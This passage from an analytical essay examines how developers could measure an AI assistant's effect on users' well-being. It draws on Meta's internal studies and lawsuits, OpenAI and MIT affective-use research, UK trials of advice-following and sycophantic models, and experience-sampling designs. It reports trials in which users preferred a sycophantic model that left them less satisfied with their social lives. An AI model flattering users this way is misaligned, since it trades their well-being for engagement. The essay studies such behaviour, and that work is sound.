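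*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that Meta and outside academics ran together before the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations. Participants knew what they had given up, so their expectations may account for part of these differences.

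If giving up Facebook altogether changes people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, two versions of the same assistant may well differ by less than the 0.05 assumed earlier. An evaluation of a well-being mode would then need many more answers.

### How the findings became a liability

One Meta employee worried that if the company kept bad results quiet and they leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. The districts now make that comparison in court. They also point out that in December 2020, a few months after the pilot, the Senate asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use correlated with signs of depression among teenage girls, and Facebook answered "No". The pilot result they quote isn't specific to teenage girls, so it doesn't directly contradict that answer, but the districts also cite Meta's own surveys of teenagers.

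This research has helped make the lawsuits expensive. In *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the court refused to dismiss one Kentucky district's claims before trial, which means only that a jury could hear them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay American states and territories about $18 billion over ten years, though 30% of that depends on what YouTube and TikTok do (Meta, 2026). News From The States reported that the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said Meta's "own internal research" had confirmed the harm.

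In September 2021, a day after *The Wall Street Journal* published leaked research on Instagram and teenage girls, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to senior colleagues that he was considering changing how the company studied social issues, according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues after research got it in trouble*. He remarked that Apple didn't seem to study such things, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. Platformer reports that Meta sharply cut its internal research and data sharing after the leak, although the company says it remains committed to research.

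The districts' case is largely that Meta failed to warn and made misleading statements, so Meta could have weakened it by publishing early. But publication would not have removed the risk, because plaintiffs can use evidence that a product is harmful whether or not the company hid it. A well-being mode would produce such evidence continuously. If Anna reported feeling worse every month and the assistant kept reassuring her, her answers would be a dated record of what the developer knew, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer never to ask how she felt.

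### The case for measuring anyway

Zuckerberg made the same point publicly in October 2021, in a note to staff reproduced in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*. He wrote that attacking companies that study their own effects signals to others that it is "safer not to look at all". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the incentive is real. On the same day, Arturo Béjar, a consultant to Instagram, emailed him about what he called a "critical gap" in how the company approached harm, and asked it to look more closely (Bejar, 2023, *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences*).

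The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has defended experiments like the 2012 one on similar grounds. Facebook changes its News Feed all the time, and any change may affect people's moods. Some people object when a company compares two versions, even though they would accept either one if the company imposed it on everybody. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion". She argues that without the comparison, users run the same risks and nobody learns how the versions affect them.

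This argument is convincing when a developer compares two versions it would be willing to release anyway. It is less convincing when researchers hide friends' happy posts partly to see whether people become sadder, and it does not justify keeping an experiment secret from its participants. A developer could ask Anna to take part in comparisons of different versions, and then not tell her which version she has. She would have consented, and her expectations could not easily favour one version. Meta could not conceal which group people were in during Project Mercury, because people know whether they have stopped using Facebook.

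Researchers outside the company could also measure users' well-being. Under the 2026 settlement, Meta will share data from consenting users with a new independent foundation for research on teenagers' well-being. The foundation's researchers would have less reason to hide a bad result, but they would hold another set of sensitive records, drawn only from people willing to share them. The settlement's separate audits of Meta's compliance may be less open. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, told Tech Policy Press that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

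## Trials that linked chatbot use to later well-being

Like Meta, OpenAI has studied its users' emotional lives both by searching records it already held and by running an experiment with volunteers. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, which OpenAI wrote with the MIT Media Lab, introduced both studies in March 2025. Since then, other researchers have run their own trials with paid participants, some of them larger.

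### What OpenAI learned from its ordinary users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They expected speech to lead to more emotional conversations than typing. Each day from late 2024, OpenAI identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages. Anyone identified once stayed in a group of "power users" for the rest of the study. OpenAI compared this group with randomly chosen users of the same feature.

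A language model, not a researcher, read each conversation and answered up to 25 questions about it, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether the assistant had used a pet name like "honey". The model started with five broad questions and answered a detailed one only if the answer to a related broad question was yes. It made about 36 million of these judgements on more than three million conversations. OpenAI kept the answers for the study but not the text of the conversations.

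OpenAI also showed both groups a pop-up survey of 11 questions and received 4,076 responses. Most of the questions were about ChatGPT, such as whether people considered it a friend or would be upset to lose access to it. The last was about whether using it had changed their desire to interact with other people. None were about loneliness or life satisfaction, so the survey was a better measure of attachment to a product than of well-being.

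Emotional use was concentrated in a few people. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI followed these people for up to three months. Their rates mostly stayed flat or fell, but a small group became steadily more emotional. A well-being mode would most need information about this group. Even with months of data on each of them, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or something else in their lives, such as a bereavement or a break-up, had caused the change.

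### Why OpenAI also ran an experiment

Records of ordinary use can also be misleading about cause and effect. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers for emotional cues triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to use voice, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. The earlier difference probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

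A company can instead survey its users before and after a period of use, but this has a similar weakness. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) covers users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, and its authors were evaluating their own product. After four weeks, people reported better sleep and more satisfaction with their lives and relationships. But many had been in distress when they started, and people who seek help at a low point often improve anyway. A before-and-after comparison can't separate that recovery from the chatbot's effect.

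Researchers recruited 2,539 people for the OpenAI and MIT experiment, and 981 completed it. Each participant received a special ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text only, a voice with an engaging personality or a voice with a formal, distant one. They also randomly assigned each person personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

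Participants filled in four established scales, which measured loneliness (1 to 4), social contact with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use of ChatGPT (1 to 5), which covers things like preoccupation and loss of control. Participants also answered short questions about their mood after each day's session.

On average, people finished the month less lonely but socialising less. These changes are weak evidence of ChatGPT's effects because the experiment had no group without a chatbot, which Phang and colleagues list among the things they would change. People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. This doesn't show that heavy use causes isolation, because participants chose how long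 to talk, and those who socialised less at the start tended to talk for longer.

The results for voice depend on a questionable adjustment. Voice users reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users once the researchers adjusted for how long each person had used ChatGPT. But an engaging voice may itself keep people talking longer, and adjusting for time would then remove part of the voice's effect. Comparing the randomised groups without this adjustment would be easier to interpret, although by the sample-size formula used earlier, two groups of 109 can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.38 standard deviations or more.

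### Who could see which records

The two studies handled people's data very differently:

| | Ordinary users | Paid volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | Software labelled them, and OpenAI did not store the text for the study | Researchers could analyse the text and audio closely |
| Survey | 11 questions, mostly about ChatGPT | Repeated scales for loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use, with daily mood |
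| What connects the records | OpenAI's internal user identifier | An account created for the study |
| Basis for using them | OpenAI's policy on user data; the survey was optional | Explicit informed consent |

OpenAI's researchers linked the data inside the company. For power users, they used the internal identifier to join each person's survey answers to the labels on that person's conversations. They did not use the identifier to bring in any other account data, and they analysed the random group's survey answers only in aggregate. The MIT researchers advised on the survey questions, but OpenAI's staff carried out the analysis of ordinary users. Only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough of their conversations in English for the joint analysis.

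This protects users' privacy, since nobody at OpenAI had to read Anna's Sunday conversations to count how many were about loneliness. But the labels are still sensitive. A list showing that a user sounded lonely on 40 of the last 90 days reveals a lot about that person, even without the text of the conversations. OpenAI needed such a list to follow individuals over time, because a method that reports only on groups of conversations could not have tracked them.

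The study is weaker on consent. Phang and colleagues write that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being, which is a much better rule than Facebook followed in 2012. But they apply it only to experiments, not to observation. Someone who talked to ChatGPT a great deal one evening could be placed in the power-user group without opting in. OpenAI relied on its general data policy for this, much as Facebook had.

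### When people like an assistant that does them no good

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, have run two of the largest trials with recruited volunteers. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Participants were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice.

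The second trial, with the University of Oxford, tested how strongly a model seeks a relationship with the user, a trait that matters for Anna. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much the model did things like joke, claim feelings or show a personal interest by using a steering vector, a set of numbers applied to the model's internal calculations as it read and wrote. Adding the vector made the model warmer and subtracting it made the model colder, and users could not easily talk the model out of its assigned manner. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or British politics.

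In the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 Americans had a sycophantic model, a neutral one, a challenging one or no assistant at all. The main results of the three trials for later well-being were these:

| Comparison | When people answered | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on a personal problem, against a chat about hobbies | Two to three weeks after one conversation | Overall well-being: −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
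| Relationship-seeking model, against a relationship-avoiding one | After four weeks | Emotional health: 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05). Social health: 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Emotional topics, against political ones | After four weeks | Emotional health: −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| Sycophantic model, against a neutral one | During three weeks | Satisfaction with social interactions: −0.20 |

A negative number means the first group did worse. The differences are in standard deviations, except in the first row, which uses a combined score from ten questionnaires that is probably on a similar scale. The brackets give the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

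These differences are small, but a developer who trained on users' immediate reactions would have made the assistant warmer and mainly increased their attachment to it. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, and the warmer models had brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. Yet their users reported about 6 points more sadness when each week's conversations ended.

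The evidence on sycophancy supports the same conclusion. In a separate experiment in the same paper, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging models without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. In the three-week trial, people assigned to that model became less satisfied with their social interactions than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. This is probably the best evidence so far that people can prefer the version that leaves them worse off, which is the main argument for a well-being objective.

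The effect on social satisfaction is one result among many, and the researchers had preregistered that measure only as exploratory. They found no significant effect on three of their four main outcomes, including whether people felt understood by others, and the models did not differ in their effect on mood. The social satisfaction result needs to be replicated before anyone trains an assistant on it.

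The results near zero also don't rule out effects that a developer would care about. The range for personal advice includes a harm of 0.05, the difference assumed earlier between two versions of an assistant. The range for relationship-seeking models just reaches that value. Anderson and colleagues support their proposal by citing the advice trial as evidence that people take an assistant's advice without their well-being improving. This is accurate, but the trial tested only one 20-minute conversation with a single model. The control group also talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off with no conversation.

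A trial without an AI-free group can also make a lack of benefit look like harm. Kirk and colleagues compared their participants with 1,506 people who had used the model only once. People who discussed emotional topics for a month had about the same emotional health as the one-time users, and those who discussed politics had slightly better emotional health. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

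Even a clear difference can be hard to interpret. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a ten-day trial in which people reflected on their careers with a GPT-4o agent or in an online journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. The agent may have unsettled people for no good reason, or it may have helped some of them notice that they were in the wrong job. If Anna became less committed to her partner, a developer would find it just as hard to decide whether to reward the assistant for it.

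### Small gains from giving an assistant more personal data

Some of these trials also tested whether personalising an assistant helps. Luettgau and colleagues randomly chose some participants and gave the model their demographic details, questionnaire results and answers to 16 questions about their problem. Compared with people who got advice without personal details, these participants were slightly more likely to follow the advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher. But it was no higher than that of people who had talked about hobbies, so the personal details may only have made up for the discomfort of discussing a problem.

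Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, and it made the model seem slightly more like a friend, but it had no effect on their emotional or social health.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested two kinds of personalisation on 992 people who sought relationship advice from an AI for five days. Some used a model with access to their conversations from previous days, some used a model with a profile drawn from a long survey, and the rest had neither. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The trial measured what people thought of the AI and its advice and how much they disclosed, and it ended on the fifth day, so it can't show whether anyone's relationship improved.

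So far, the benefits to well-being have been too small to justify collecting much personal data. Commercial assistants may do better because they can draw on hundreds of conversations, and Luettgau and colleagues suggest that their result for advice-following could be a lower bound. But greater influence on what people do would help only if the advice were good.

The Google DeepMind survey also shows how quickly a trial accumulates sensitive data. Participants took a median of 26 minutes to answer questions covering psychological scales, life events, lifestyle and personal circumstances. Everyone completed the survey, but only one group's model used the answers, so a developer following data minimisation would need another reason to collect them from the remaining two-thirds. Akbulut and colleagues explained the study to participants afterwards and let them request permanent deletion of their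 survey answers, chats and outcome scores. Deletion is easy to offer after an evaluation, but if the company had trained a model on the records, deleting them would not remove what the model had learned.

People may also share more as a trial goes on. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who discussed emotional topics felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than those who discussed politics. The gap grew from about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the first week to 9 in the fourth. A well-being mode reserved for intimate subjects could therefore collect its most sensitive data from the people who have used it longest.

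### Dropout, self-selection and being watched

Mitchell and colleagues blame some of the dropout in long trials on the need to use a chatbot at scheduled times. Only 39% of the people recruited for the OpenAI and MIT experiment finished it. To count as finishing, a participant had to complete the main surveys, hold at least ten conversations in the assigned format and miss no more than three daily surveys in a row. These rules exclude people based on what they did after the experiment began, so the results could miss the effects of a voice that drove lonely people away.

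Other trials lost far fewer people. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% by asking for only one return visit and paying £18 an hour for it, up from £12 for the first session. Kirk and colleagues let people miss one session a week, and 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed until the end. High dropout therefore results partly from design and pay.

In the sycophancy trial, 15.7% of people with an assistant did not finish all 12 sessions, while 10% of those without one did not finish their two surveys. The researchers report that dropout did not differ significantly between groups, but the figures for that test match a comparison of three groups, presumably the three with an assistant. Comparisons between the AI models are therefore safer than comparisons with no AI. The researchers kept dropouts in their assigned groups and estimated their missing results from the available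 answers. This works well if dropouts fare about as well as similar people who stay, but it cannot correct for people who leave because the assistant made them miserable.

Participants also selected themselves before the trials began. The British trials recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and matched their samples to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not match them by willingness to discuss personal problems with a chatbot, for which participants were paid £12 an hour. Akbulut and colleagues told participants that they could skip any question in the opening survey, but did not invite back 82 people who had skipped an exceptional number or given very uniform answers, because the personalised model needed enough material to work with. This was reasonable for the experiment, but it probably removed some of the people who cared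 most about privacy.

OpenAI's survey of ordinary users was no more representative. People chose whether to answer it, and it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Having data on every user doesn't help a company much when it needs answers that only a few people will give.

Being watched can affect people's answers as well as their chats. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some people may have reported both following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it. In the sycophancy trial, participants did not know which version they had, so observation should have affected every group in roughly the same way. The measured difference between two versions can be accurate even if both groups talk more cautiously than they would at home.

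Good privacy protection could make participants less guarded. Luettgau and colleagues told people before they agreed to take part that their chats and other data would be stored only on the researchers' secure system. The records still linked each person's conversation to later answers about depression and anxiety, but the institute, not the company that made the model, held them. A developer could copy this arrangement by paying an outside group to test its assistant and return only the averages.

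Later uses of the data need limits too. The platform for the career trial timestamped every message to the millisecond. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* reused the trial's data to audit how well the agent had followed its instructions. The audit is useful, but participants may have expected only a study of career reflection.

### What paid volunteers can and cannot provide

A large enough panel of volunteers can show whether one version of an assistant is worse than another on average. By the simple calculation used earlier, reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,280 answers per version, and none of these trials was that big. But the OpenAI and MIT experiment paid $100 to each person who completed it, and at that rate the 12,560 people needed to compare two versions would cost about $1.3 million, which is little for a company that serves hundreds of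 millions of users.

The privacy argument for a panel is just as strong. Participants know they are in a study, get paid and can leave, and the company learns nothing new about its other customers. A developer that wants only to evaluate its assistant therefore has little reason to link ordinary users' chats to their well-being.

Natural use is harder to reproduce. Anna opens the app on Sunday evenings because she is worried, while a volunteer opens it because a session is due. The researchers in the sycophancy trial also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement would matter. The effect across ordinary requests is probably smaller. But some people use an assistant much more than any trial would require. Most participants in the OpenAI and MIT experiment did roughly the minimum, and only a small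 group went far beyond it.

Panels are likely to miss rare harms. Suppose an assistant contributes to a mental health crisis in one user in 10,000 each month. A month-long trial of 2,000 people would have an 18% chance of including at least one case. To reliably detect a doubling of that rate in a new version, a developer would need roughly 235,000 people per version. Yet even at the original rate, a service with 400 million users, about the number ChatGPT had each week in early 2025, would have 40,000 cases a month.

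Ethical safeguards make these harms even rarer in trials. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to check every reply and replace any that looked harmful. They later estimated that 22 of their 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen at least one such reply. They also limited each person to one structured conversation, partly for safety. These decisions were right, but they mean the trial provides little evidence about vulnerable people who talk to an unfiltered assistant every night.

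A company can search for such cases among its own users, which is the best argument for using platform data. But the record may stop at the critical moment. If a user suddenly stops writing, she might have made up with her partner, switched to another assistant or gone into hospital, and her account would look the same in each case. The company would have to contact her or get information from someone else to find out what happened.

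Training needs more data than these panels can supply. The OpenAI and MIT experiment produced 31,857 conversations, but only 981 people had a complete set of scores at the end, which is one set of final scores for about every 32 conversations. Mitchell and colleagues call for more datasets that link conversations to measured outcomes, and trials like this one are the most respectful way to build them. Such trials may be enough to check whether a behavioural marker, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's view, is associated with better outcomes later.

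These trials are not enough to work out the value of individual kinds of reply. The experiment on reassurance described earlier, with 628,000 answers per version, would cost about $126 million at $100 a person and test only one kind of reply. A developer could reduce the cost by taking much less of each person's time, for example by asking a single question on their phone instead of scheduling a month of conversations and surveys.

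## Experience sampling: asking people how they are during the day

In experience sampling, psychologists ask people short questions about their state at moments spread through ordinary days. The method used to be too cumbersome and expensive for more than small groups, but smartphones made larger studies practical around 2010. Two early apps show what the method can measure and how much other data a phone can collect.

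### Two apps that asked people how they felt

Track Your Happiness, an iPhone app from Harvard University, contacted people at random moments during their waking hours. *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (Killingsworth and Gilbert, 2010) analysed answers from 2,250 adults. Participants rated how they felt from 0 to 100, chose what they were doing from 22 activities, and said whether they were thinking about something else. Their minds were wandering in 46.9% of the answers, and they rated their happiness about 9 points lower when this happened. When their minds wandered to something unpleasant, their ratings were about 24 points lower.

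Mind-wandering accounted for 10.8% of the variation in each person's happiness over time, while activities accounted for 4.6%. A developer would therefore learn more by asking users what they are thinking about than by asking what they are doing, but their thoughts are also more private. If Anna is at a friend's birthday party but worrying about her partner, an app that doesn't ask about her thoughts will record only that she was in a bad mood at a party.

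By default, Mappiness, a British app, prompted users twice a day between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. They rated their happiness on a slider and said whom they were with, where they were and what they were doing, while the phone recorded their location by GPS. MacKerron and Mourato (2013), in *Happiness is greater in natural environments*, analysed 1,138,481 answers from 21,947 people over about six months. People were happier outdoors in almost every kind of natural place than in a city, and by the sea the difference was 6 points out of 100. The analysis compared each person only with themselves, so the result can't be due to happier people living near the coast. However, people may go to the coast when they already feel well.

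Mappiness needed locations because its research question was about places. MacKerron and Mourato matched each position to a map of land types and to the nearest weather station. But only 7.5% of the answers came from people who were outdoors, and the analysis used land type and weather only for those answers. About half came from people at home, so the app collected many home locations that added little to the main result. The phone could instead have looked up the land type and sent only a word such as "woodland".

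### What momentary answers get right and what they miss

People who rate their past month rely on memory, and people in a bad mood remember bad events more easily. If Anna filled in a monthly questionnaire in a low mood on a Sunday evening, she might forget that she had felt fine from Tuesday to Friday. Prompts at random times would catch some of those days. They are also better than a question at the end of each conversation, which would measure her mood only when she had just been worried enough to open the app.

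Mood is only part of well-being, though. If Anna left an unhappy relationship, she might report two months of misery and later consider leaving the best decision she ever made. In *Momentary PERMA*, Heshmati, Kibrislioglu Uysal and colleagues (2023) tried to measure more than mood by rewording 15 questions from the PERMA Profiler for the present moment. They sent 160 American students six prompts a day for two weeks. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers to "I am feeling joyful" and 60% for "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life". The rest came from changes within each person. Because answers about meaning vary less within each person, a developer gains less from repeating the question and could ask it once at the start and once at the end.

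### Burden, missed prompts and the effect of being asked

Asking people more questions does not always lower their response rate. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) randomly assigned 313 students to three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Students who got nine felt more burdened but answered about the same share. In a second experiment, 282 students got either 33 or 82 questions three times a day for two weeks. The longer questionnaire affected neither burden nor response rates, but each person's mood ratings varied less from one prompt to the next. These students may have tired and answered less carefully, which a developer who counted only completed questionnaires would not notice.

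Response rates vary a lot between studies. *Understanding health behaviours in context*, a review of 633 studies with a median length of 14 days, gives a pooled rate of 81.4%. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 adults in four European countries answered 63.4% of prompts on average, and fewer at weekends and later in the day, when Anna is usually at her worst. Mappiness users, who could take part for as long as they liked, answered 48%. Some of them told MacKerron and Mourato that after a while they replied more readily when they felt good. The main findings held when only each person's first ten answers were used, but this kind of drift could make an assistant's users look happier than they are.

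Regular questions might also change how people feel, or how they describe it. The strongest worry is about people in serious distress, and the evidence there is fairly reassuring. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, people with suicidal thoughts showed no systematic change in mood or suicidal thinking as the prompts accumulated, though the sample was too small to rule out harm to a few of them. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* found that participants became clearer about their own emotions over time, regardless of how many prompts they received each day.

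If a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant and questions both groups equally often, any effect of being asked should mostly cancel out in a comparison of the two, like the effect of being watched.

### Randomising many moments for each person

So far, each participant in a comparison has had one version of the assistant throughout. A micro-randomised trial instead assigns a treatment again and again to the same person. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth*, describe the design for HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app decided at random whether to suggest some activity, with a 40% chance of doing so, and then counted the person's steps over the next hour. It skipped moments when the person was unavailable, for example because they were driving. The effect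 at moment $t$ is

$$\beta(t) = E[Y_{t+1} \mid I_t=1, A_t=1] - E[Y_{t+1} \mid I_t=1, A_t=0]$$

Here $Y_{t+1}$ is the step count in the following hour, $I_t=1$ means the person was available, and $A_t$ is 1 if the app made a suggestion and 0 if it didn't. The formula is the average step count after a suggestion minus the average after no suggestion.

This design needs far fewer people than an ordinary trial to detect an effect, because each person contributes many comparisons. *Refocusing of Attention on Positive Events Using Monitoring-Based Feedback and Microinterventions*, a plan for a trial with chronic pain patients, calculates that 35 people randomised once a day for 42 days are enough to detect an effect of 0.18 standard deviations. An ordinary trial with one answer per person would need about 970 people.

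An assistant suits this design because it already chooses how to respond in every conversation. When Anna asks whether her partner is losing interest, the developer could randomly assign the assistant to reassure her or gently challenge her, then ask about her mood the next day. The developer would need the assigned style and the mood score, but not the conversation. A program would have to recognise the topic as she wrote, and the developer should check a few volunteers' transcripts to confirm that the assistant followed the assigned style. If Anna mentioned harming herself, the program should treat her as unavailable for random assignment and the assistant should give the safest reply it has.

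*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 25 trainee therapists practised on simulated patients, starting sessions when they chose, as users of an assistant do. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities. Trainees rated the activity that combined AI feedback with reflection on individual remarks 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale than the simplest activity. But in the session after it, they scored lower on asking good questions. Louie and colleagues suggest that trainees may have been trying techniques the software didn't measure. With so few trainees and several skills tested, the drop could also be chance. If the drop is real, it is another case of people approving of something that did not help them.

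A larger trial used mood as its outcome. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, sent 373 adults one of six kinds of mental health tip, or none, each day for 60 days, and three hours later asked them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. No kind of tip raised the average rating by more than 0.06 points. Judging by the standard errors, the trial could reliably have detected an effect of about 0.15 points, or 0.08 standard deviations, so any average benefit was probably small.

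People's ratings rose over the first two weeks. In the wider trial of the same programme, symptoms of depression fell by 25%, but people who got tips did not improve significantly more than people who got none. Ordinary recovery, the easing of the pandemic or the daily mood question itself may have caused the improvement.

The design's main weakness is that it measures the outcome too soon. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing among such designs, recommends micro-randomised trials for effects over the next few hours and other designs for effects over months. Reassurance would probably do very well in a trial that asked Anna how she felt three hours later. Asking the next day is better, and asking later still is better again, but by then she may have had another conversation. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) develops a method for estimating longer-term effects from these trials, but the influence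 of one reply after three months is still tiny.

### A sampling scheme for an assistant

Suppose a developer wants to compare two versions of its assistant and randomly assigns 250 volunteers to each. It sends all 500 people five prompts a day for 14 days, or 35,000 prompts in total. Each prompt asks ten questions on topics such as mood, loneliness, sleep and who they are with, and the phone adds its location to each response. If people answer 80% of the prompts, the developer collects 280,000 answers and 28,000 locations.

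How small a difference in mood could this detect? If $n$ people use each version and each gives $m$ answers, the smallest difference that the developer has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$D = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(0.364 + \frac{0.636}{m}\right)}$$

standard deviations. The 0.364 is the share of variation in Heshmati's "joyful" question that comes from lasting differences between people, and 0.636 is the share that comes from changes within a person. Extra prompts reduce only the second part. The table applies one cut after another:

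| Cut | What the developer collects or keeps | Smallest detectable mood difference | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 280,000 answers, 28,000 locations | 0.154 | |
| Two prompts a day | 112,000 answers, 11,200 locations | 0.157 | Less detail about changes within a day |
| Four questions per person | 44,800 answers, 11,200 locations | 0.157 | Weaker results for questions other than mood |
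| No location | 44,800 answers | 0.157 | Nothing about effects of place |
| Five mood categories | 44,800 coarser answers | 0.158 | Almost none |
| Early deletion | 500 rows of six values | 0.158 | No new analyses later |
| End after 14 days | Nothing further | 0.158 | No evidence about later months |

Sending two prompts a day instead of five removes 60% of the data, but the developer could make up for it with only 4.5% more people. The true figure is probably even lower, because the formula treats each answer as independent, and a person's mood at noon resembles their mood at two. A low response rate also reduces power only slightly. If people answered only 48% of the two daily prompts, as in Mappiness, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 0.157 to 0.161. The bigger risk is that people skip the prompts on their worst days.

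The developer can shorten the questionnaire in two ways. It could ask everyone about mood and assign each person a random three of the other nine questions for the whole study. Only a third of the volunteers would then answer each of those nine, which raises the detectable difference to about 0.27. Or it could rotate the nine questions, so that everyone answers each of them at a third of the prompts. Heshmati and colleagues did something similar, asking a random two out of three questions on each topic. Rotation loses much less statistical power, with a detectable difference of about 0.17, but it builds a profile of each person on all ten questions. The fixed subset protects people better, and it is the right choice if mood is the main outcome.

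A study loses almost nothing by not recording location, because randomisation evens out people's surroundings too. The circumstances MacKerron and Mourato recorded, including company, activity, weather and place, together explained only 13.5% of the changes in each person's happiness.

Replacing a slider from 0 to 100 with five categories adds a rounding error that is small compared with ordinary variation in mood. It also does little for privacy if each person's answers stay linked, since a series of 22 answers in five categories can still be enough to single someone out. Adding random noise to each answer would protect privacy better but reduce statistical power more.

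Early deletion is therefore the most valuable of these cuts. As each answer arrives, the study's server can add it to that person's running totals and erase it. At the end, each of the 500 rows holds only the version used, the number of prompts answered and four averages. These 3,000 values are about 1% of what the first design would have collected, and they are enough for the planned comparison. Because the individual answers are gone, the developer can't look for patterns it didn't plan for or discover later that a software fault spoiled one weekend's answers, so it should test the system on a small group first.

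The fixed end date is the most serious limitation, because a two-week trial can't show how anyone fares after three months. The developer could instead send the same 28 prompts in two separate weeks, one at the start and one three months later. If nobody dropped out, the smallest difference the trial could detect from the second week alone would be about 0.163. This design would lose only slightly more statistical power, but the developer would have to keep each volunteer's identifying code for three months.

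None of these schemes can detect the difference of 0.05 assumed earlier between two versions of an assistant. Detecting it with two prompts a day for two weeks would take about 2,460 people per version, compared with 6,280 if each person answered once. Unlimited prompts would only reduce the number to about 2,290. Experience sampling needs fewer people but collects many more answers from each, roughly 55,000 mood answers per version instead of 6,280. For a simple evaluation, asking many people one question is usually more private.

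The method is more useful for finding out which kinds of reply help. Suppose the same 500 people each have six relevant conversations in two weeks, the developer randomises the assistant's style each time, and 80% of the conversations are followed by a mood answer the next day. These 2,400 answers could be enough to detect an average effect on next-day mood of about 0.1 standard deviations. Each answer would also follow a conversation of about ten replies, whereas Anna's questionnaire after three months covers 360. The mood answers are therefore a much better training signal, but an assistant trained on them would learn to improve users' mood the next day, even if that made it worse a month later.

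Personalising is harder. If Anna had 36 such conversations in twelve weeks and answered every time, an assistant could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 standard deviations or more from her data alone, which is 17 points on a 100-point scale. Most effects of a single conversation are likely to be far smaller, so an assistant that claimed to have learned what works for Anna would usually be guessing.

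### Letting people change their minds

A volunteer who agrees to two weeks of mood questions can't know in advance how they will feel about them later. HeartSteps let people switch its suggestions off for 4, 8 or 12 hours. *Dynamic consent* describes a more complete arrangement, in which participants can change their permissions at any time through a website or app, and anyone who receives their data also receives their choices. A participant could allow mood questions but refuse to have their answers linked to their conversations, and could later withdraw from the whole study.

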